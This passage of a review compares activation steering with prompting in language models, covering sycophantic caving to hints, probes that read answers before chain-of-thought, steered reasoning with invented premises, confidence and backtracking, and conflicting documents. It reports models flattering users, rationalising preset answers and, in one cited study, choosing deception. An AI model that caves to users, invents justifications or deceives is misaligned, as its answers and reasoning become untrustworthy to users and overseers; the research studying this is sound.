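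Armstrong's commitment direction is a partial parallel for yes/no questions. It was also a natural-sized change at one token and one layer, and adding it reproduced some of the coupling. As in the puzzle, Armstrong made the edit at the token where the changed information entered the text, so it could still affect the computation at later tokens. But no rule determines exactly how calling chess a game should affect a judgement about whether it is a sport, so Armstrong couldn't check the later computation as strictly.

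### A prompt effect that works at natural size

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a more successful attempt to turn added text into a vector. It studies multiple-choice questions that contain a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and uses the term "caving" for when a model chooses that option.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no assistant training, rarely gave in to hints when the questions were in a chat format. Adding eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant raised the rate from 0.22 to 0.69, although none contained a hint. The chat roles seemed to matter, because when the same eight texts were in the prompt as plain question and answer pairs, the hints had no more effect than without any added text.

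Gupta and colleagues built the vector from activations at the last token before the answer. Using questions without hints, they recorded these activations with and without the eight exchanges in the prompt and averaged the differences. They then added the vector to prompts without the exchanges at a strength of 1, which by construction equals the average change that the exchanges cause.

On 120 other prompts, the vector produced caving rates of 0.53 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. The rates were 0.18 and 0.17 with a random vector, and 0.18 with no vector. In an earlier run, raising the strength to 2 or 3 never increased caving, and a strength of 3 reduced accuracy. Shih and colleagues found the opposite, since their vectors worked only when they were many times larger than the natural change.

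The evidence has some weaknesses. Forty-five of the test prompts shared a question with a prompt used to build the vector. The random vector had the same length as a different steering vector from the study, so it isn't an exact control for size. On another set of questions, asked in the chat format without hints, the base model answered only 3% correctly without the exchanges, compared with 25% with them. The vector may therefore cause caving by helping the model answer questions in a chat, rather than by making it more willing to agree.

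### What could explain the different results

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Shih and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the changed text supplies | A specific task, shown by examples | Ordinary dialogue before a question |
| Position of the edit | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt |
| Layer | 7 in Qwen, 8 in Llama | 12 and 14 in Llama |
| Source of the vector | Outputs of one or three heads | Whole activation |
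| Text that remains | Examples with the wrong answers | The question, its options and the hint |
| Result | Log-odds of the right answer | Share of prompts answered with the hinted option |

The position of the edit can't explain the disagreement, because both edits were at the last token. The source of the vector can't explain all of it either, because Shih and colleagues' transplant used the whole activation from the correct prompt and also failed.

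The layer is a more likely cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that Gupta and colleagues link to caving are mostly in layers 15 to 20, just after the layers where they steered. One of these, head 24 in layer 17, was also the strongest head that Sun and colleagues found in their study of persuasion in an earlier Llama 3 model. By layers 12 and 14, the added exchanges may already have changed the last token in a way these heads can use.

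The text that remains in the prompt may matter just as much. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the hint is still in the prompt, so the vector doesn't need to specify an answer, and a small change in how the model uses the hint could be enough. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the vector has to counteract ten misleading examples.

The measures could also make the results look further apart than they are, because a small shift can change answers that were nearly undecided. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much their vector shifted the log-odds.

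Running both experiments across the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reporting the results in log-odds would separate these explanations. If the translation transplant started to work after layer 13, the choice of layer would explain much of the disagreement. If it still failed, the misleading examples would be a more likely cause. For yes/no answers, the best test would copy the change that a relevant prompt makes and then check questions with opposite wording.

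### Prompts push harder at some tokens

The comparison so far has treated the change a prompt makes as one vector at one position. But a longer prompt or reply has many positions, and the change can be much larger at some than at others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured the change at each token. They ran a model twice on the same reply, once after a prompt that asked for a behaviour and once after the plain prompt, and took the difference between the two runs.

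When a prompt made Llama-3.2-3B's replies sycophantic, the model's activations changed a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The changes were consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could either agree with the user or take another direction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every chosen position, so it is too strong at some tokens and too weak at others.

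Heyman and Vandeputte instead estimate a strength for each token from its activation:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\,z$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $z$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The direction $w$ and the number $b$ determine how much of $z$ is added at each token. If $w \cdot h_i + b$ is −1.2 at one token, 0.3 at the next and 2.5 at a third, then with $\alpha = 1$ steering adds nothing at the first, $0.3z$ at the second and $2.5z$ at the third.

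To learn $w$, $b$ and $z$, they generated replies with the prompt and kept those that another language model judged coherent and found to show the behaviour. They then ran the same replies without the prompt and adjusted $w$, $b$ and $z$ until the steered activations were as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version steers at a single layer, and another learns separate values for every layer. They also tried training for the probability of the reply instead of the match between activations.

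The main test scored replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed each of three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To compare the methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte estimated each one's score at the strength where its replies were as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
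| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying the strength by token scored 9 to 25 points higher than a fixed vector trained in the same way. When steering was applied at all layers, the difference ranged from 3 points lower to 5 points higher. Much of the improvement over the usual difference in means therefore comes from steering at more layers and training on prompted activations. Both all-layer methods scored higher than prompting in two of the three models, and the token-specific one also scored slightly higher in the third.

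The method worked less well on instructions about format, such as avoiding commas or producing a title. Its best all-layer version matched or slightly beat prompting in two of four models, but Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of instructions with steering and 85.7% with the prompt. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones. A single direction at each layer may be too simple to represent what these prompts do.

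### How close the imitation gets

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the distance between steered and prompted activations, relative to the size of the change the prompt makes. An unsteered model scores 1 and a perfect match scores 0. Single-layer steering scored above 1 on average at the layer where they added the vector, so it matched the prompted activations less closely than no steering did. The score fell below 1 in later layers, which seem to turn part of the unnatural change into something closer to the prompted state.

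A score above 1 can exaggerate the mismatch because it gives a lot of weight to tokens that the prompt hardly changes. Suppose a prompt moves three tokens by 0.5, 0.5 and 5 in one direction, and steering moves each by 2 in the same direction. The errors are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Dividing them by the prompt's changes gives 3, 3 and 0.6, which average 2.2. Steering scores much worse than doing nothing, which would score 1, even though it moves the third token, which the prompt changes most, closer to its prompted state.

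The all-layer version with token-specific strengths gave the closest match. From layer 10 onward in Llama-3.2-3B, it matched the activations from the original sycophancy prompt more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did. Steering can therefore recreate much of a prompt's internal change when researchers train it to do so, but an ordinary steering vector, which lacks that training, may not. The method also has a narrower use than prompting, since *Steer Like the LLM* covers single instructions and not full system prompts.

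These experiments used long replies, which give a model many chances to express a trait. A one-word Yes or No is a single token, so differences between reply tokens matter less. The same formula could still vary the strength from question to question, because the activation just before the answer depends on the question. It could apply no steering where the vector would do harm, but for a given $\alpha$ it could not reverse the vector's direction, because the estimated strength is never negative. Armstrong's results suggest that a shared direction sometimes needs to be reversed, so a method for yes/no answers would have to learn the sign of the steering strength as well as its size.

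## Steering an answer before the model reasons

Most of the experiments so far measured an answer that the model gave straight away. Many models now write out their reasoning first (a chain of thought), so the Yes or No may come hundreds of tokens later. The probability of Yes then depends on the reasoning $r$ that the model happens to write:

$$P_{\text{Yes}} = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid r)$$

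Steering can change which reasoning the model writes, or which answer it gives after that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning favours Yes in 20% of a model's runs, and the model then says Yes with probability 0.9. In the other runs the reasoning favours No, and the model says Yes with probability 0.1. The overall probability of Yes is 0.26. If steering raises the share of runs with reasoning that favours Yes to 60%, the overall probability becomes 0.58. If steering instead adds 2 to the final log-odds of Yes without changing the reasoning, it becomes 0.56. These probabilities are almost the same, but in the second case nearly two thirds of the Yes answers follow reasoning that favours No.

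### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a model's answer is already present before the first word of its reasoning. It used five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking whether a conclusion follows from a few clues, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The letters A and B were randomly assigned to the Yes and No options, so a signal for Yes couldn't simply be a signal for one letter.

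Their probe was the mean activation at the final colon when the model later answered Yes, minus the mean when it later answered No. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that a random Yes case scores higher than a random No case. They also replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per model and task, first with three dots and then with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
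|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicts the model's own answer, not just the correct one. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe scored 0.988 at predicting its answers. A probe that tracked only the correct answers couldn't have predicted so many wrong ones.

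Even when a probe can predict the answer before the model reasons, the reasoning can still change it. For Qwen2.5-7B on anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect, yet wrong reasoning changed 78% of the answers. Cox and colleagues say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", which fits these results better than their statement elsewhere that the models are highly robust to changes in the reasoning.

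The probes were weak on logical deduction, probably because the model works out its answers as it writes. Reasoning raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on this task from 65.4% to 89.6%. But removing the reasoning changed few of the correct answers, so a weak probe doesn't prove that an answer depends on the written steps. The model may compute the answer at a later token, or represent it in a form that one direction can't capture.

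### Steering while the model reasons

Cox and colleagues then used the probe's direction as a steering vector. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered it towards the opposite answer by adding the vector at every token after the prompt. The strengths ranged from 2 to 20, so even the lowest was twice the average difference between the Yes and No cases.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers, but random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe, also flipped many. Their effect levelled off near 50%, as we would expect if a strong push reduced the model to guessing between two options. The gap between the two kinds of vector at the same strength is therefore better evidence than the flip rate alone. The probe's direction always flipped more answers, and the gap was largest in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, mainly because random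 vectors had less effect on these larger models.

The flip rates also exclude replies without a readable answer, and such replies became more common as the strength increased. If half of the replies were unreadable and 60% of the rest flipped, only 30% of the original questions would have a clear opposite answer.

### Invented premises and unsupported conclusions

One of the sports questions asks whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. The correct answer is No, because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. When steered towards Yes, the model instead writes that Messi is a basketball player. Yes then follows without any change to the premise about free throws.

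Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. They call it non-entailment when the premises are true but don't support the answer, and hallucination when the reasoning has both faults. GPT-5-mini sorted the replies in which steering had produced a wrong answer. The most precise published breakdown comes from a random sample of 200 that the researchers had it classify twice. These are the first results, with invented examples in the second and third rows:

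| Fault | A steered reply about Messi | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented premise | He plays basketball, and free throws are part of basketball, so Yes | 23.5% |
| Unsupported conclusion | He plays soccer, and free throws are part of basketball, so Yes | 20% |
| Both | He plays tennis, and free throws are part of basketball, so Yes | 54% |

GPT-5-mini classified the other 2.5% as sound, which must be a mistake because every answer in the sample was wrong. Its two classifications agreed on 81.5% of the replies.

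More than half of the sample was therefore bad reasoning. This share grew with steering strength and was consistently higher on logical deduction. In an earlier pilot with Gemma-2-9B on the sports task alone, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports 34 unsupported conclusions and 31 invented premises among 69 flipped answers, so at most four had both faults. The mix of faults depends on the task, the model and the steering strength.

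The Messi reply suggests that steering changed the answer by changing the reasoning, while a conclusion that the reasoning doesn't support suggests that steering changed the answer directly. However, Cox and colleagues added their vector at every token, including those of the final answer, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from steering the last few tokens. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would separate the two routes.

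The pilot argues that steering did not simply corrupt the model's facts and leave it to reason properly from false premises, because the false premises have to fit together. In the Messi case, the model changed the player's sport, while in another case it correctly called De'Aaron Fox a basketball player but called the bicycle kick a basketball move. The pilot concludes that the model was probably planning its reasoning around a chosen answer. But a simpler explanation without a plan may be enough, because the model has already read about the free throw when it names Messi's sport. A vector that makes the player and the action seem to belong together would therefore favour "basketball" at that point.

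*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in models from three families. Steering them along a direction for an option's correctness made them invent reasoning for that option, though less often on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

### Models trained to reason

The five models that Cox and colleagues steered can reason when asked, but they weren't trained to think at length before answering. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was, the probe was weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering worked hardly better than using random vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on their written reasoning.

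*Therefore I am. I Think* found much larger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model began reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of questions whether it would call a software tool. The study did not test steering on GPT-OSS-20B because that model uses different parts of its network for different tokens, which requires another technique. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore be due to the method.

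Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, which allows a useful comparison. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

| Question set | Direction of the push | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Towards a tool call | 29% | 62% |
| When2Call | Away from a tool call | 18% | 49% |
| BFCL | Towards a tool call | 27% | 53% |
| BFCL | Away from a tool call | 20% | 26% |

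Reasoning made the model easier to steer. The vector acts on every token the model writes, so a longer reply gives it more chances to change the answer, and the model reads each altered sentence as it continues writing. The decisions may also have started closer to zero log-odds in reasoning mode, but flip rates don't measure that. A vector for an unrelated true/false decision flipped no answers in either model.

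The reasoning changed differently depending on the direction of steering. On When2Call, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards a tool call, and the reasoning in 53 of these flips contained invented facts, values or user wishes. For example, when a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume, the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Among 27 flips away from a tool call, the most common change was longer hesitation, which occurred in 18. Doubt is enough to avoid a call, while making one requires a reason and often a value to fill in.

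### Confidence and stopping

A model that reasons before answering can stop at different points, a variable that one-word answers don't have. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They examined answer proposals, which are sentences where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. After each proposal except the last, it often backtracked with a word like "Wait" or "But".

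They built two difference-in-means vectors:

- **Stopping:** the average activation at the end of final proposals, minus the average at the end of earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues call this a commitment direction, but it separates stopping from continuing, not Yes from No.
- **Confidence:** they added a sentence after each proposal that had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The vector is the average activation at the end of that sentence for high ratings, minus the average for low ratings.

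The table shows how far apart the results were when they added each vector and when they subtracted it:

| Model | Probability of backtracking, stopping vector | Probability of backtracking, confidence vector | Stated confidence, stopping vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

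The confidence vector changes both stopping and stated confidence, but the stopping vector has little effect on stated confidence. If stopping and confidence were the same variable, each vector should change both. Adding the vectors hides some of this difference, because a rating of 8 can rise by only one point before it reaches the top of the scale. Subtracting them avoids this limit. The confidence vector then lowered the rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points, and the stopping vector lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6.

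The two directions were also almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence vector worked best. The confidence vector affected backtracking most in the middle layers, while the stopping vector remained effective up to the final layers. The logit lens linked the stopping vector's negative side to words like "However" and "But". The stopping vector may therefore act mostly on the next word, while the confidence vector may change something earlier that backtracking partly depends on. Confidence isn't the only cause of stopping. Unsteered models sometimes stopped reasoning and settled on an answer because they had already spent so long on the question.

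Neither vector specifies an answer. If a model has tentatively answered No, more confidence should make it stop there, whereas a vector towards Yes should change that answer. Cheng and colleagues didn't test yes/no questions, but their accuracy results show the risk of increasing confidence too early. Weak steering from the first token shortened Olmo's replies but lowered its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, the score was 79.2%.

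### Suggesting an answer in the prompt

A prompt can also supply an answer before the reasoning starts. In the best-known early test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that such cues can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The review also cites a warning that tests of whether a model mentions a hint can overstate how misleading its reasoning is.

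In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran a newer test on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question without a hint and then with a hint towards each option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the text marking the "correct" choice, or an answer already written into the model's own turn, much like the earlier answers in Armstrong's experiments. The prewritten answer changed the model's choice most often, and the tag did so least often.

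They trained a probe only on replies that never mentioned the hint, to predict before any reasoning whether the model would switch to the hinted option. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. Most of Cox and colleagues' scores were higher, but this task is harder because the probe has to predict whether the hint will change the answer, not just what the answer will be.

They also tracked how well a probe could identify the hinted option during the reasoning. In one case with Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. The model's attention heads could still read the hint from the prompt throughout, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had lost it.

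A hint seems to work gradually. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning produced with a hint, added longer and longer portions of it to prompts without the hint, and measured how often the model then reached the hinted answer. That rate usually rose steadily over many sentences. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in reasoning that followed a hint, so hints may work partly by reducing backtracking, as the confidence vector does.

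Other choices can depend on one sentence of the model's reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied models that could either deceive someone or be honest. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations to estimate the probability of deception at that point. In 16% to 58% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model, a single sentence raised that probability by more than 0.3. Steering the model just before such a sentence could have a much larger effect than the same steering elsewhere.

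A model can justify an answer it already favours without being given a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for cases where a model gave contradictory answers to pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and supported each answer with plausible reasoning. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, both now old models.

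None of these studies compares a model's reasoning on the same yes/no question when one run includes a hint and another uses a steering vector. Cox and colleagues steer without hints, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave steering for later work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) comes closer. It builds a vector from the difference between a neutral question and the same question with a user's wrong suggestion, then tests the vector on both versions. But it adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt and scores the answer options directly, without examining any reasoning.

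Cheng and colleagues compare text and steering at the same points in the reasoning, but they measure whether the model stops, not which answer it gives. Adding a confident sentence after a proposed answer made the models stop reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did, but steering was much better at preventing an immediate "Wait" or "But". A neutral sentence that repeated the answer had about 40% to two thirds of the confident sentence's effect on stopping, so repetition accounted for much of that effect.

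To compare the hint and the steering vector fairly on yes/no questions, researchers would first adjust them until they changed the final answer equally often. They could then count how many of the changed answers relied on invented premises and how many contradicted the reasoning before them.

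## Direct comparisons of prompting and steering

Most comparisons of prompting and steering measure which method scores higher at its best, usually on longer replies, without first matching the strength of the two.

### Rankings on open text

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published the best-known ranking of prompting and steering methods, *AxBench*. They gave Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B ordinary requests and tried to make each reply include a certain concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

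Some of the steering methods were familiar, such as difference in means. Others took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and usually have a language model label each one by the text that activates it.

Another language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it addressed the request ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

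$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. For example, a fluent reply that mentions bridges often but ignores the request gets 2 for fluency, 2 for mentioning bridges and 0 for following the request. Its overall score is 0, although the ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well if it influences the model so strongly that the replies stop making sense.

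Prompting scored highest, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came second. Only one steering method came close, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained to both detect and produce the concept. Difference in means did worse, and sparse autoencoders did worse still. But difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept.

Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using five requests and tested it on five others. Steering did worse than prompting even though it had an adjustable setting that a prompt lacks. However, five requests are very few for choosing a strength. The score penalises both methods for damage to the reply, but it doesn't measure damage to the model's other abilities.

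*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) again found that prompting worked better than steering overall, and that adding examples to the prompt improved results further. But the gap depended on how specific the goal was. Steering matched or beat prompting at the coarsest of three levels and fell well behind at the two finer ones. If the pattern carries over to yes/no questions, steering will compete best on coarse goals, such as making a model say yes more often, rather than fine ones, such as making it call chess a sport without changing its other answers.

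Other work from 2026 improves the steering methods themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders had done badly partly because of how researchers chose the features. With a better selection method, the features came close on AxBench to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. They probably still trail prompting, which beat fine-tuning on that benchmark. The token-specific steering that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompts also compared well with prompting on AxBench. Their result is the better evidence that the gap between steering and prompting comes from the usual vectors and not from steering itself.

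Steering can also take much more work than writing a prompt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, note that choosing a steering strength can require hundreds of steered replies for each vector. They avoid this search by training the strength together with the direction. They also add the vector at only a few prompt tokens, which worked better on AxBench than adding it at every token of the prompt and reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often keeps much of the effect and harms general abilities less.

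These results are encouraging for yes/no answers. Some of steering's disadvantage on long replies may come from editing hundreds of tokens, which a one-word answer doesn't require. But AxBench can't be used to test this, because its steering scores come from open text and its only binary task is detecting a concept, not changing an answer.

### Steering where a prompt had failed

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho also tested whether steering could help where their prompt had failed. Their instruction to point out any conflict between the two documents had worked on Qwen 0.8B in 529 of 1,500 cases (35.3%). The model left the question open in 336 of these, and in the other 193 it mentioned the conflict but still favoured one document. Another 181 replies ended too early to judge, so the success rate among complete replies was about 40%.

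Assefa and Cho built two difference-in-means vectors from these replies, using the activation just before each reply began. The first, at layer 17, separates replies that disclosed the conflict from replies that gave only one side. The second, at layer 23, separates replies that stayed neutral from those that chose a side. The model had the same instruction in every case, so the vectors can't simply encode its presence.

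They then took new cases in which the model had ignored the instruction. To reduce the influence of what the model already knew, they kept the 109 in which it gave neither answer when asked without the documents. These are the results when they added the vectors as the reply began:

| Steering | Strength | Replies that disclosed the conflict, out of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Disclosure vector | 6 | 20 |
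| Disclosure vector | 8 | 29 |
| Both vectors | 10 and 12 | 46 |

With both vectors, 27 of the 46 replies took no side, but 56 of the 109 still gave one document's answer without mentioning the conflict.

The 46 successes amount to 42%. This rate can't be compared with the prompt's 35.3%, because Assefa and Cho chose these cases because the prompt had failed, so the prompt's score on them had to be zero. Suppose a prompt succeeds in 60 of 100 cases and steering alone succeeds in 40, independently of the prompt. Steering would still succeed in 16 of the 40 cases where the prompt failed, despite being the weaker method overall.

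The instruction was also still in the steered model's prompt, so the experiment compares a prompt with the same prompt plus steering, and shows that steering can add to the prompt's effect. Both vectors together worked in 58 of 141 cases, before Assefa and Cho narrowed the set to 109. If they worked equally often on all 707 one-sided replies, and undid none of the successes, the overall disclosure rate would rise from 35.3% to about 55%.

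A second prompt might also have fixed some of these cases. Assefa and Cho tried only one wording of the instruction, but for steering they built two vectors from hundreds of labelled replies and could choose among layers and strengths. The figure of 46 comes from the best combination. They also did not compare side effects. They report no test of the steered model's general abilities, and no check on whether it also announces conflicts between documents that agree. That check would serve the same purpose as the control questions used to detect a general shift towards yes.

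### Choosing a source and disclosing a conflict

Following one document or the other is a choice between two answers, much like Yes or No. To change which document the model followed, Assefa and Cho built a third vector at layer 13 from the difference between activations when the model gave the second document's answer and when it gave the first's. They tested the vector on 100 new questions, asking each one with the documents in both orders.

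Without steering, the model followed document 2 in 51.5% of cases. At a strength of +3, this rose to 74.7%, and at −3 it fell to 32.2%. In log-odds, the shifts are about +1.0 and −0.8. With positive steering, 41 answers moved to document 2 and one moved away from it. Random vectors of the same size left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%.

Disclosure was harder to control. Even vectors more than three times as strong, relative to the activations, produced disclosure in fewer than half of the failed cases. The disclosure signal is clearest before the reply starts, while the source signal is clearest around the words that give the answer. This difference in timing fits Assefa and Cho's view that choosing a side and disclosing the conflict are separate events, so changing which document the model follows wouldn't necessarily make it disclose that the other document contradicts it.

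The source experiment did not compare steering with a prompt, such as the obvious one telling the model to rely on document 2, so we can't say whether steering or prompting controls the choice better.

The results were weaker in a second model, Gemma 3 1B. Steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 trials, 27 of them in the intended direction, compared with two for a random vector. The wording of the reply changed in 83 trials. However, Assefa and Cho used a nominal strength of only 0.05 and steered only during the reply, while in Qwen they also steered the end of the prompt. The weaker steering may partly explain the weaker results. They did not try to steer disclosure in Gemma.

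### Steering against a user's suggestion

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* is the most direct test here because it compares prompting and steering on the same questions. The questions were multiple choice, not yes/no, and the aim was to stop a user's wrong opinion from changing the model's correct answer.

When the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the log-odds of that option against all the others rose by an average of 5.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. A rise of 5.6 multiplies the odds by about 270. Yet across a wider set of opinions and expressions of doubt, Llama changed 57.4% of its correct answers and Qwen changed 51.3%. Qwen probably gave its original answers much higher odds to begin with, so it took a larger shift to change them.

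The researchers steered with the vector from the previous section, which captures the average change that a user's suggestion makes at the last token of the prompt. They searched for the layer, strength and sign that most increased the score of the correct option relative to the suggested one.

They compared the vector with two system prompts. The short one told the model not to be overly agreeable and to check whether a user's claim was correct. The long one told it to put truth above approval, treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and not give way just because the user pushed back. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed under each kind of pressure:

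| Model | Pressure from the user | No intervention | Steering | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | States an opinion or doubt | 57.4 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wants a certain answer | 57.7 | 40.5 | 4.3 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Objects after the answer | 84.7 | 83.2 | 25.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gives an argument | 89.7 | 85.3 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | States an opinion or doubt | 51.3 | 50.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
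| Qwen2.5-7B | Wants a certain answer | 73.6 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Objects after the answer | 38.1 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gives an argument | 72.1 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

In Llama, steering prevented about 4% of the changes that followed a stated opinion or doubt, while the short prompt prevented 62%. The advantage of prompting was less consistent in Qwen. When the user gave an argument, steering did slightly better than either prompt.

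The small effect of steering may be due more to this particular vector than to the method. The suggestion remained in the prompt, so it could still affect later layers after the edit. The search also rewarded a higher average score for the correct option, and that score can rise a lot without changing which option the model picks.

Both methods had side effects. These are accuracies on unrelated tests, in percent:

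| Model | Test | No intervention | Steering | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.0 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.4 | 21.6 | 37.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 85.0 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 39.6 | 36.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
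| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 77.4 |

The short prompt succeeded in Llama but lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 21 points. Prompting's advantage over steering in that model is clearer with the long prompt, which prevented more changes than steering under three of the four kinds of pressure and did less damage on all three tests. In Qwen, steering had little benefit or harm, and the prompts had more of both.

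Steering could also increase reversals on questions of a different kind from those used to derive the vector. On a set of moral judgements, user pressure reversed 33% of Llama's verdicts without intervention and 66% with steering. The two prompts lowered the rate from 33% to 18% and 14%. In Qwen, steering raised the rate from 54% to 62%, and the long prompt raised it to 61%.

The comparison didn't match steering and prompting on strength or side effects. The researchers searched for a steering layer and strength but used the two prompts as written. This extra tuning makes steering's poor result in Llama more convincing. A fuller test would plot the changes prevented against the accuracy lost, at several steering strengths and for prompts of varying firmness.

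A model should sometimes change its answer, because the user or another source may be right. Across the two open-weight models, interventions that reduced agreement with the user also reduced agreement with sources described as reliable, and the two reductions were correlated at 0.90. Half of the claims in this test were true and would have corrected a mistake. Both prompting and steering may therefore work partly by making the model less likely to change its answers in general.

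Unmodified models show the same trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also followed reliable sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Frontier models followed a wrong opinion about as often when told that the user would never see the answer. They seem to treat the opinion largely as evidence and give it too much weight.

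### Reports of consciousness under both methods

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used both prompting and steering to study what models say about themselves, where there is no agreed answer to check against. They don't claim that the models are conscious, and their results can't settle that question.

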